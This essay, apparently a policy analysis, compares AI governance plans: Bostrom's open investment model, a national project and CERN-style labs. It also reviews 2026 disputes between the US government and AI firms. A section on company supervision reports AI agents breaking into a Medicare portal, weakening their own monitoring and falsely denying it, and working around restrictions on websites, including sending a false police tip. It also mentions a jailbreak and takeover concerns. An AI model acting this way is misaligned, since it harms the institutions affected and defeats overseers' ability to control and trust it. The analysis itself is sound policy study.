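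The effect also depends on whether the rival trusts the United States to let it keep its profits. If the rival thinks the chance of that is only 50%, the advantage of racing rises again to 13.2.

This calculation leaves out military power, which is probably a stronger motive than profit. Bostrom accepts that China might continue its own project even if it owned many shares in American companies and trusted the United States to respect its ownership, because the US government could still refuse to sell it the most capable AI.

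### Comparison with public and international projects

Bostrom compares OGI with an American Manhattan Project, an international laboratory like CERN and an intergovernmental company like Intelsat. An American government project would exclude the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere. He measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has an equal share, to 1, when one person has everything. The American project would score about 0.96 even if all Americans shared in it equally, while he estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide.

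This argument is reasonable for money, especially since taxes on the company and its investors would spread the profits further, but it works less well for power. A majority in the idealized national project would take well over 100 million Americans, while very few people could control a majority of shareholder votes. Three asset managers (BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street) already control about a quarter of the votes in the companies of the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. Bostrom compares asset managers to elected representatives, since investors choose where to put their money, but most savers probably choose a fund for its returns rather than how it votes.

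OGI has a clearer advantage in incentives. Executives and investors could keep their companies, whereas the alternatives would nationalize them or set up a powerful public competitor. Private money could also pay for most of the work. A laboratory like CERN would need large public contributions, and its international staff would make it hard to keep secrets, which particle physics has much less need to do. A company like Intelsat is closer to OGI because its members invest and expect a return, but it would have fewer private owners with a personal reason to defend it. Bostrom grants that such a company might seem more legitimate than a foreign corporation, and that its members would be more likely to avoid American tax on their profits.

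*Open Global Investment comparisons and critique*, an overview on LessWrong, rates the models on these and other points. The ratings follow Bostrom's opinions where he gives them, but many are the overview's own.

| Model | Time to set up | Concentration of power | Ability to enforce safety standards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OGI with one company | Months | Low | Medium |
| OGI with several companies | Months | Very low | Medium |
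| Manhattan Project | Years | High | Medium to high |
| CERN | Years | High | Medium to high |
| Intelsat | Years | Medium | Medium to high |

The "low" rating for OGI with one company is hard to accept. If the government has helped a company absorb its competitors, that company controls the country's most advanced AI. Forethought considers the risk of a coup especially serious when one project is far ahead. The rating makes sense only if the shareholders and the government can control the company.

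Speed is the best argument for OGI. If AGI is a few years away, a new treaty organisation may not be ready in time, while company law, stock exchanges and regulators already exist. A company could start under ordinary law, and governments could add a treaty later. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter (*AI #132 Part 2*), mocks Bostrom for reinventing capitalism with the rule of law and light regulation.

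The parts of OGI that would do most to reassure a rival don't exist yet. Binding promises not to nationalize, special shares for cooperating countries and shared off switches would all require negotiations, and some would probably require Congress to act. A weak form of OGI without these measures can be set up quickly, but the strong form, which provides much of the benefit for international relations, could take years.

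### If the government takes the company

Bostrom trusts property law more than treaties because Congress can override a treaty with a later statute, which leaves the other country with no remedy in American courts. But the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires due process and just compensation when the government takes private property, and foreign shareholders can sue to enforce it.

One of his examples of a broken treaty is the 1868 Treaty of Fort Laramie, which guaranteed the Black Hills of South Dakota to the Sioux. After the discovery of gold there, the army seized the land in 1876–77. The Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that this was illegal and awarded $100 million, which the Sioux have refused because they want the land back.

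The case also illustrates a weakness of OGI, which is that the law protects a share of the profits much better than a share of control. The Fifth Amendment allows the government to take property as long as it pays. An investor who wanted dividends might accept compensation, but a country that had invested to gain a say over superintelligence would be in much the same position as the Sioux.

Mowshowitz doubts that the law would protect even the profits. He thinks the plan's main weakness is its assumption that the rule of law and a normal economy will continue. He cites the American government's treatment of the chipmaker Intel as evidence of how suddenly it can break norms, and he considers the idea of investors suing during an AGI emergency a joke. He still thinks moving towards many parts of the model would be an improvement.

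A commenter on Bostrom's paper similarly argued that President Trump had left the United States unable to guarantee anything credibly. Bostrom called this an overstatement. He pointed out that foreigners still buy American assets and that the interest on 30-year government bonds, which would rise if lenders lost confidence, is not very high by historical standards. If people still trust America's property law but not its other commitments, that would be a reason to base agreements on property. This is a good answer for ordinary investments. But a government might gain far more by seizing a company on the verge of superintelligence than by cheating its lenders in normal times.

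The main protection against seizure that Bostrom proposes is political. Influential people in the host country who own shares would lose money if the government took the company, so they would have a reason to resist. Multinationals do something similar in countries with uncertain rule of law by bringing in prominent local families as co-investors. Such shareholders could deter a government that wants the company's profits, but they would probably be less effective against one that believes it is about to lose a war.

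Another commenter objected that China, the second most likely home for a leading company, gives investors much weaker protection. Foreign investors already seem wary of China. *Reforms in Corporate Governance Could Boost Appeal of US Stocks, Economy* (Bhagat and Terjesen, 2025) reports that foreigners own 17% of American stocks but only 3.4% of Chinese ones. Bostrom replied that a Chinese version of OGI would, by definition, include reliable protection, so the objection makes that version less likely but no less desirable. This is true, but a government deciding whether to invest needs to know whether the host government will honor those protections.

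### Whether anyone could restrain the company

A third commenter thought OGI amounted to letting companies do as they like. Bostrom answered that the government would still regulate companies or form a public-private partnership with them, rather than run its own project or hand the work to an international agency. Either the company or the government could veto a dangerous system, whereas in a Manhattan Project only the government could.

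Two vetoes are much better than one if they are independent. If the company and the government each have a 30% chance of approving a dangerous system, both will approve it only 9% of the time. If fear of China sways them both, that figure could be close to 30%. The government also can't veto a system that the company has hidden from it.

Bostrom conceded that OGI doesn't particularly address an AI that tries to take over on its own initiative, but said that all the governance models share this problem. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of superintelligence, disagreed, arguing that a plan to halt development before superintelligence would address it directly. Bostrom accepts that OGI is the wrong model for people who want to stop AGI completely, but he thinks developers are more likely to align AI than governments are to shut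 it down.

Shareholders can restrain a company only if they have enough votes and know what it is doing. Companies often stay private to avoid disclosure rules, whistleblower provisions and activist investors, which are among the main things that make listed companies more accountable. Bostrom suggests attracting private companies to the stock market with special share classes, exemptions from some regulations or a listing somewhere with light disclosure requirements, such as the Cayman Islands. These concessions would widen ownership but leave the new owners with less power over the company.

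Shareholders may also want things that are bad for other people. Bostrom expects them to care about more than dividends, because AGI would affect their own lives. That should make them wary of a catastrophe that could kill everyone, including them, but it gives them less reason to oppose a seizure of power that would make them richer.

Courts have never had to restrain a company with decisive power. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no company today earns as much as 1% of world GDP. A company stronger than the state could ignore court rulings. Bostrom mainly intends OGI for the period before full superintelligence, when courts should still be able to restrain the company, and he hopes people will find something better to replace it afterwards. One commenter warned that by then the company might be too powerful for anyone to change the arrangement.

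Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor, also objected that OGI would legitimize a huge windfall for founders and early investors who had made the world more dangerous. Dai had turned down an early chance to invest in Anthropic to avoid adding to existential risk. Bostrom opposes confiscating the gains of people who followed the existing rules, but would allow higher taxes, such as an extra 10% on incomes above $1 trillion.

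### The same company with different watchers

Regulators would have to keep up with very fast progress. Bostrom compares this to a military campaign, which nobody can run by issuing regulations because commanders have to use their judgment as events unfold. He therefore suggests regular meetings between the company and a government task force, government representatives inside the company, or an oversight board that monitors it continuously.

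This is close to the Oversight Committee in *AI 2027*, though Bostrom is much more hopeful about a company in the lead. The AI Futures Project calls the extreme concentration of power in that committee a "less-than-desirable" part of its better ending. Bostrom's company would also answer to outside investors and the courts, and he thinks its place in civil society would make it more transparent than a project run by the security services. In the two-probability model, he considers a private leader more likely to be accountable, so he sees less need to replace it.

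His view depends on outsiders learning enough to object, and foreign shareholders would make this harder. If OpenBrain had to tell its investors what Agent-4 could do, any Chinese investors would learn it too. Bostrom notes that the United States already restricts the voting rights and access to information of some foreign investors in defence companies. It would have even stronger reasons to do this with a company building superintelligence, so foreign owners might lose their influence when they most needed it.

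## How the US government and AI companies have acted so far

Bostrom's plan needs a government that treats AI companies lawfully and companies that tell outsiders what they are doing. Aschenbrenner's plan needs a government that courts and elections can restrain. *AI 2027* predicts that a company will hide its problems until somebody leaks them. Events up to December 2026 allow only a partial check on these assumptions, because nobody has superintelligence yet. But officials and executives have fought over powerful AI and made mistakes with it that others have tried to correct.

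### A contract dispute with the Pentagon

The US military was already using Claude, Anthropic's AI, under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, head of the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense), told his staff to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a later court opinion, Hegseth met Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept that wording.

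The department backed its demand by threatening to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous for the military and the second that it is too important to do without. Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth applied the label, and three days later his department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. The administration also told every other federal agency to stop using them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that no American business had received the label before.

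The government had serious reasons. Emil Michael, an under secretary, wrote that Anthropic could alter Claude's guardrails and weights, and that one of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael doubted the company would keep its software running if it disliked a mission. Anthropic suggested the department had misunderstood the conversation, and said it had no remote "kill switch". Hegseth's position also has a democratic argument in its favor, because voters choose the officials who command the army but not the leaders of Anthropic.

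These reasons make a stronger case for finding another supplier than for the label, which also kept other contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. The government didn't treat the danger consistently either. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cites reports that by early June the National Security Agency, which is part of Hegseth's department, was using Anthropic's most capable model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. The 180 days had not yet run out at that point.

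Hegseth had acted under two laws, so Anthropic challenged him in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco permanently barred one set of measures. She found that the designation was retaliation for the company's public criticism and that there was no credible threat behind it, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that she also blocked the government-wide ban and an order that would have stopped military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

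On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. It rests on a 2018 law about the security of government purchases, which defines risk more broadly. The majority held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without a bad motive, and that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training even if it cannot turn the old one off. The majority also found that Hegseth had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety. Judge Henderson dissented. She thought the law concerned deception and sabotage, and warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

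The August ruling is evidence for Aschenbrenner's view that American institutions can restrain a president's officials, but the September ruling is evidence against relying on them too much. He proposed training the AI in an automated government to follow the constitution, as officers must. On the majority's reading, a company might count as a security risk if its AI refused an order that the Secretary considered lawful, however honest its reasons. The Secretary would then have considerable influence over which refusals an AI learned.

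The courts were also slow by the standards of these documents. Nearly six months passed between the label and Lin's ruling. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain at its August 2027 pace would have done about twelve years' worth of algorithmic research in that time. The case isn't over. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

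Competition protected both sides in the meantime. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms and survive because it had other customers, though it says the label cost it billions of dollars in business. The Pentagon could insist because it had other suppliers, and OpenAI, xAI and Google all accepted terms allowing any lawful use, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. A merged project would have left neither side with an alternative, so one of them would have had to give in. But competition did much less to protect the limits Anthropic wanted, because the military could get AI without them from other companies.

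### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government's second confrontation with Anthropic was over who could use the company's AI. In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations, to help them repair their systems. Soon afterwards the White House asked Anthropic not to expand access. Officials worried that the model would reach the wrong people, and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more customers as well as the government.

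No law gave the White House this power, and Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, called the result an "informal, highly improvised licensing regime". Shakeel Hashim, who reported this in Transformer, criticized the government for having no thresholds and making up its policy as it went along, though he didn't think companies should decide alone either.

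On 2 June the president signed an order that, according to the Cairo Review, rejected licences for frontier models and created a voluntary route for companies to give the government access 30 days before release. A week later Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a strongly safeguarded version of the new Mythos 5. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to get permission before giving any foreign national access to either model. Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality, and the order covered some of its own staff, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the Commerce Department's order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

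Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 past its safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had mentioned it to officials. The Decoder, citing Axios, reports that at least five other companies also raised the alarm. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, with at least $13 billion in the company. In Bostrom's model, shareholders restrain a reckless company by voting, but Amazon had more effect by telephoning the Treasury.

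Accounts of the next few hours differ. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that officials had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that he had refused. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that senior officials called the order a last resort after hours of talks. In *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026), a source at Anthropic said the company got a call at one o'clock giving it 90 minutes to take the models down, with no details of the threat.

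Officials had some reason to be impatient. They had approved 111 trusted organisations for Mythos, and Anthropic later told them that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut the company off when asked, but the episode damaged trust. Even before Fable came out, the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls.

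The technical case for the order looks much weaker. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that the jailbreak was narrow and revealed only minor, known flaws. When the company later tested the technique on other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and all the models it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the one working demonstration of an attack in Amazon's report. Anthropic is an interested party, but the government and rival companies could easily check these claims. If the claims are right, the order removed a model from hundreds of millions of people over something they could still do with the models left on the market.

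Aschenbrenner expected the government to respond to AI slowly and clumsily. In June it acted quickly, issuing the order about a day after Jassy's call, but its response was still clumsy. The nationality rule was a poor way to keep a model from foreign hackers because it also shut out American hospitals and security teams. It also contradicted the policy the president had signed ten days earlier. An official told Axios that any future model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the government before release, which suggests that the process would not be voluntary.

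Nobody outside the executive branch corrected the order. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, thought it was on "very shaky legal ground" because Congress had not designed export controls for AI that people use over the internet. No court ruled on that question, because the two sides settled first. On 26 June officials let a group of American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June they lifted the controls.

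By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless requests than before. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also lists promises to give officials early access to its most advanced models, assign staff to help test them and set aside computing power for government research. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) notes that open hostility with the administration could have obstructed the sale. The settlement is therefore much better evidence of the government's bargaining power than of whether it had been right.

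It is also relevant to two of the plans already discussed. Bostrom would protect investors against expropriation, but the government can switch off a company's main product without taking any property, and it is far from clear that the owners could claim compensation. Aschenbrenner expects America's allies to limit how the United States uses superintelligence, but the June order made no exception for them. A British member of parliament complained that hospitals and researchers had lost a tool they were using, and the former French prime minister Édouard Philippe said that others can cut off any infrastructure they control.

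### Companies as their own supervisors

Aschenbrenner's main evidence against companies is the failed dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023. OpenAI's board said he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

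The board had the formal power to replace the chief executive, but it knew too little about the company and had no support from staff or investors to make the decision last. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. *AI 2027* describes a similar outcome, in which protests by OpenBrain's staff stop the White House from removing their chief executive. The episode is weaker evidence about whether Altman deserved removal. The directors explained their decision badly, and a law firm's review for the new board concluded in 2024 that his conduct had not required it. The board's check on Altman probably failed both because he was too powerful and because the directors made mistakes.

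By 2026 the companies also had to supervise AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) counted 19 cases of misbehaviour that OpenAI had published by 16 October, most of them from May or June. In June, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal. The government learned of this only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

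Two other cases come closer to the plot of *AI 2027*. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes one of them, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken their monitoring systems, and one agent then falsely denied it. OpenAI said the cause might be harmless excess persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. Its researchers caught the behaviour, which counts in favour of their competence, but their inability to explain it put them in roughly the same position as OpenBrain's safety team when it writes its memo about Agent-4.

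Anthropic reported similar problems on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by government agencies, usually by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. The site marked the tip as spam, so the tip did little harm. But Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic then cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, a measure with significant drawbacks, which suggests it took the problem seriously.

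The real companies have behaved better on disclosure than the fictional OpenBrain, which would have published none of this. The number of incidents each company reports is a poor basis for ranking them, because a company that reports 19 may look harder, or be more honest, than one that reports two. The delays are more revealing. A government and a police department both learned months later that an AI had interfered with their systems, and they depended on the developer to find out and tell them. A less forthcoming developer could probably have kept quiet for longer.

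### Employees and executives who ask for limits

Some employees of AI companies have also pressed for outside control. In July 2026 more than 1,100 of them signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They were asking for limits on their own employers, but a signature gives a company no particular reason to change its plans. Employees also risk much less by signing a letter than by threatening to resign, as OpenAI's employees did in 2023 to restore their chief executive.

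Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November. He proposed that the law require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. A company with a much stronger model would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. The waiting period would apply something like the common rule in Gan's model to the stage when AI speeds up AI research.

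*AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies ask for regulation to keep out competitors. The suspicion is reasonable in general, since a firm worth a trillion dollars can afford evaluators more easily than a startup can. It is less plausible for the waiting period, because only companies at the frontier would have to wait.

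A better test is whether a company supports legal text that would restrict its own choices. Anthropic did poorly on this in October, when Politico published a bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would have needed no licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by convincing a court that catastrophe was imminent. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, and Anthropic called that wording imprecise and promised to rewrite it. After the events of June, a company might have good reasons to want a judge involved, but the requirement would also make a dangerous model very hard to stop. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell which consideration mattered more to the company.

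### Merger or piecemeal control

While Aschenbrenner predicted The Project for 2027 or 2028, another forecast from 2024 expected *soft nationalization*, in which the government gradually gains control of private AI companies through contracts, orders and rules, without owning them. The forecast argued that buying or seizing companies worth trillions of dollars would be impractical, that a takeover would damage the competition behind America's lead, and that officials could get most of what they wanted more cheaply.

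| | Aschenbrenner | Soft nationalization | December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who develops the leading models | One merged project | Private companies | Competing private companies |
| How the government gains control | It runs the project | Separate measures, added as worries grow | A procurement ban, an export order and early testing |
| What Congress does | Pays trillions and confirms officials | Passes some rules, while agencies use existing powers | No frontier AI law yet |

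Soft nationalization clearly fits events better so far. The measures listed under that term include both restrictions on customers and government testing before release. The Cairo Review describes a path that starts with government access to information, followed by conditions on release, then secret military development, and outright nationalization only if all of those fail. By December 2026 the United States had done much of the first step and some of the second. President Trump had also shown interest in public stakes in the leading companies, which would go a little beyond soft nationalization.

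This success is less impressive than it looks, because the forecast allowed for so many measures that almost anything short of a takeover would have confirmed it. It was wrong, or at least too optimistic, in predicting that officials would avoid actions that would hold back American AI, since they suspended the country's most capable public model. Aschenbrenner was right that security would draw the government in, and his deadline hasn't passed. A serious theft or an AI-assisted attack could still lead to a merger, but the companies would need to go from fighting over contracts to sharing a laboratory in about two years.

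Congress could replace executive discretion with law, but it hasn't. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three major proposals as they stood on 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would put government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a separate bill to ban superintelligence.

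Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, which makes a strong law more likely, but President Trump would still have to sign it or Congress would have to override his veto. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, so even if it passed in January, they would begin in the middle of 2028, near the end of the period Aschenbrenner gives for The Project. Until then, a company that wants to know whether it may release a model has to ask the administration, and the answer may depend on the company's relationship with the administration.

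### From these disputes to superintelligence

In each of these cases, the side with power still needed other people. Anthropic obeyed an order it considered unjustified because it needed customers, investors and the protection of the courts. The Pentagon needed somebody else's software, and OpenAI's board needed the company's staff. A leader with superintelligence might not need any of them, so the fact that these leaders gave way is weak evidence that it would too.

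Good behaviour is also weak evidence of trustworthiness when bad behaviour would be foolish. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in a dispute of this size a trustworthy leader accepts correction 95% of the time, and an untrustworthy one accepts it 80% of the time because defiance would do it more harm than good. Someone who starts with a 50% chance that a leader is trustworthy should raise it only to 54% after seeing the leader accept correction, but lower it to 20% after seeing the leader evade correction. By this reasoning, Anthropic's compliance in June is very little reason to trust it in future, while a government that ignored a final court ruling, or a company that concealed a serious incident, would lose a great deal of trust.

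These incidents are also ones that people detected. An agent that lied about switching off its monitoring left records that OpenAI's staff could read, and a false police tip ended up in a spam folder. Companies that take two months to catch today's clumsy agents have not shown that they could catch one that hides evidence as well as Agent-5 does in *AI 2027*. Neither has the government, which learned about Fable 5's jailbreak from Amazon.

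## An international laboratory on the model of CERN

An international laboratory would take control of some or all of the most advanced AI away from American companies and the American government. Supporters usually name it after CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments founded together in 1954.

CERN has 25 member states and a budget of about 1.5 billion Swiss francs for 2026. It exists because no single country could afford the equipment. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, notes that more than 10,000 scientists and engineers worked for a decade on CERN's largest accelerator. Each member state has two delegates on the governing council, one for its government and one for its scientists, but only one vote, and the council normally decides by simple majority. The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research*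 limits CERN to pure and fundamental research, rules out work for military purposes and requires it to make its results generally available.

Proposals for AI borrow the public funding, the shared equipment and the scientific mission, and some also borrow the open results.

### What fits AI and what doesn't

Public funding and shared equipment fit AI fairly well. Companies have little reason to pay for safety tests that mostly help other people, and few universities can afford enough chips to study the largest models. A computing centre can also grow one rack of servers at a time, so it should be much quicker to build than a collider.

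CERN's openness would suit an AI laboratory badly. A physicist who reads CERN's results learns about the Higgs boson but can't build a collider with them, whereas anyone who downloads a model's weights has the AI. CERN could be open partly because its founders left out the dangerous work. Seifert tells this history in *all sounds good except when you look*, and admits that he pieced it together from various sources and guesses. In his account, the Italian physicist Edoardo Amaldi, who did much of the organising, turned down a professorship in Chicago in 1946 because the secrecy there shocked him. The American government supported the laboratory partly because accelerators, unlike test reactors, would keep European physicists busy without bringing them closer to a bomb. The dangerous part of AI is much harder to leave out, because a model that is good at finding software flaws can help both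 defenders and attackers.

CERN also has no commercial rivals, because its research isn't a source of profit. An AI laboratory would compete for staff and chips with some of the richest companies in the world. CFG estimates that the European version it proposes would cost €30–35 billion over the first three years. The average annual cost would be six or seven times CERN's annual budget, but Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025.

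### Three plans with one name

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, set out his own plan in late 2024. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he lists questions that the phrase "CERN for AI" leaves open, including which countries would join, who would make the decisions, and whether the laboratory would replace private AI development or work alongside it. Two people who support a CERN for AI can therefore want nearly opposite things.

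| | MAGIC | European laboratory | Growing coalition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Members | Any state that signs the treaty, perhaps starting with the US and China | EU and EEA countries, the UK, Switzerland and Canada | A few companies and countries led by the US, and eventually everyone |
| Who decides | Member states, under rules nobody has written yet | A board of national representatives | Not settled, but the biggest decisions need the widest approval |
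| Rival projects | Illegal above a set amount of computing power | Legal | Legal at first, perhaps not later |
| Reason to trust it | Its safety mandate and its many members | Control by elected governments, with independent auditors | Strong security, openness about how it works and widely shared power |

In the plan by Hausenloy and colleagues, only MAGIC could train a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations. Cloud companies would refuse larger jobs, and members would deny advanced chips to non-member countries. The laboratory's researchers would begin with models about as capable as existing ones, try to prove them safe, and build stronger ones only if they succeeded. All members would share the early products, which would be specialised tools for problems such as finding new medicines.

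*Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) gives MAGIC more powers. Companies could still train medium-sized models if they convinced a regulator certified by MAGIC that the models were safe. MAGIC would also maintain a "kill switch" for stopping dangerous AI anywhere, and governments would hold regular drills, for example by having OpenAI withdraw ChatGPT for a few minutes. In 2023 the limit would mostly have prevented the next generation of models. Companies have since trained many models well above it, so MAGIC would now have to start by shutting down or taking over existing work.

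The European laboratory in CFG's blueprint would spend at least a quarter of its resources on basic research into making AI reliable and understandable. It would at first follow CERN's rule about open results and publish its early models in full. Once models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, it would license the weights only to trusted companies, and it would keep the most dangerous models on its own servers.

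Brundage leaves open how much to consolidate, but in his preferred version the coalition gradually becomes the leading developer. Its members would first work together on secure chips and data centres, then on safety, and only then pool their efforts to build AI far beyond human ability. They could join in small steps. One company might contribute 1% of its computing power, a second might match it, and the first might then go to 3%, so that nobody took a large risk at once. He isn't sure this is the right plan, and he considers military uses one of its hardest unsolved problems.

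### How much trust each plan needs

MAGIC would need a lot of trust because, if it went wrong, no other project could match its AI. Hausenloy and colleagues base that trust on its safety-first mandate and the large number of countries behind it. Miotti adds that MAGIC would bring "democratic oversight", and cites polls in which 82% of Americans did not trust technology executives to regulate AI and 78% of British respondents wanted a global watchdog. These polls support taking power away from companies, but they are much weaker evidence that people would accept a worldwide monopoly, and the British poll was about a watchdog rather than a laboratory.

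Having many members is a better reason for trust. If American and Chinese officials worked in the same building, each side would watch the other and have good reason to report a plot. A purely American project would lack this protection. But the members could check only what they understood, and the rest of the world would have no comparable AI with which to look for hidden loyalties in the laboratory's systems. Outsiders would face the same problem with a single Western project. The host country could also seize the laboratory. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral location, such as Singapore, which would reduce the danger from the host but might make it easier for a great power to take the laboratory by force.

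Brundage tries to get the safety benefits of one project without giving anyone too much power. He wants "decentralized decision-making over centralized capabilities", and points out that electricity companies are often monopolies but have to follow public rules. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because an electricity company that defied its regulator could not defeat the police, whereas an AI project might. He also proposes more specific safeguards, such as requiring a series of visible decisions by many people before the weights can leave the data centres, and making sure staff can quickly expose false statements by the leadership. Randomly chosen members of the public might make some of the decisions.

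The European laboratory needs much less trust, because other developers would still exist if it failed or misbehaved. But it would do little to end the race and might even add a competitor. In the earlier example of three racing projects, the chance that all of them kept control of their AI was about 0.61. Adding a very careful public laboratory with a 0.95 chance of keeping control lowers this to 0.58. If the laboratory's research raised each of the other projects' chances from 0.85 to just 0.865, the overall chance would return to about 0.61, and any further improvement would raise it above the original level.

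A complementary laboratory is therefore worth having if companies use its safety research, even if it never leads the field. This is a reason to judge the European plan more by its research on reliability than by how close its models come to the frontier. The blueprint includes both goals because it is also intended to make Europe more competitive, and that commercial aim could easily crowd out the reliability research. The promise to spend a quarter of the resources on basic research is meant to prevent this.

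### Speed, staff and secrets

By Seifert's count, CERN took almost four and a half years to set up, from the first public proposal in December 1949 to ratification of the convention by all twelve founding states, and those states had American support and no urgent deadline. Miotti hoped that most of the major AI powers would sign a treaty within a year of the British AI summit of November 2023, but three years later there is no such treaty.

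CFG rejects CERN's legal form for this reason. It prefers a Joint Undertaking, a type of public-private partnership under EU law. The supercomputing project EuroHPC, which is a Joint Undertaking, started work ten months after its formal proposal but then had serious trouble hiring. According to EU auditors, it had only 36 staff at the end of 2023. CFG blames some of this on rules EuroHPC chose for itself and wants the new laboratory to pay competitive salaries. That would help, although the governments would have to defend those salaries to their voters.

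The laboratory would also need far more equipment than Europe usually buys. Centre for Future Generations' *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* estimates that matching the leading companies by 2026 would take about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. The EU's existing "AI factories" can each spend at most €400 million on computing, enough for about 5,000 of these chips. In a 2026 comment on Silicon Continent, a newsletter about the European economy, a co-author of one CERN for AI proposal no longer favoured a publicly funded rival to the leading companies.

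MAGIC would have less trouble attracting researchers, because it would be the only place where they could legally do this work. But they would have to accept isolation, monitoring of their private lives and a ban on similar work after they left. Some of the best would probably choose another field. Hausenloy and colleagues also concede that a single centre might make slower progress on safety than a variety of research groups would. As a compromise, they suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories with separate scientific leadership, which would be somewhat less secure.

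Slow research would be much less of a problem for MAGIC than for the other two plans. If the ban worked, MAGIC could take ten years over a problem without anyone overtaking it. A European laboratory that took ten years would be irrelevant, and Brundage's coalition has to stay well ahead of outsiders to have the "breathing room" for safety that he wants. MAGIC most needs to be able to enforce the ban. That would become harder as better algorithms let people train dangerous models with less computing power, and MAGIC would have to keep lowering its limit.

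All three plans would struggle to keep secrets among many members. Hausenloy and colleagues find the Manhattan Project encouraging, because its nature stayed secret from the public for years although about 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. But it did not stay secret from the Soviet Union, and Klaus Fuchs, one of the most damaging spies, joined the project as part of the British delegation. A laboratory with dozens of delegations could be even more vulnerable to spies.

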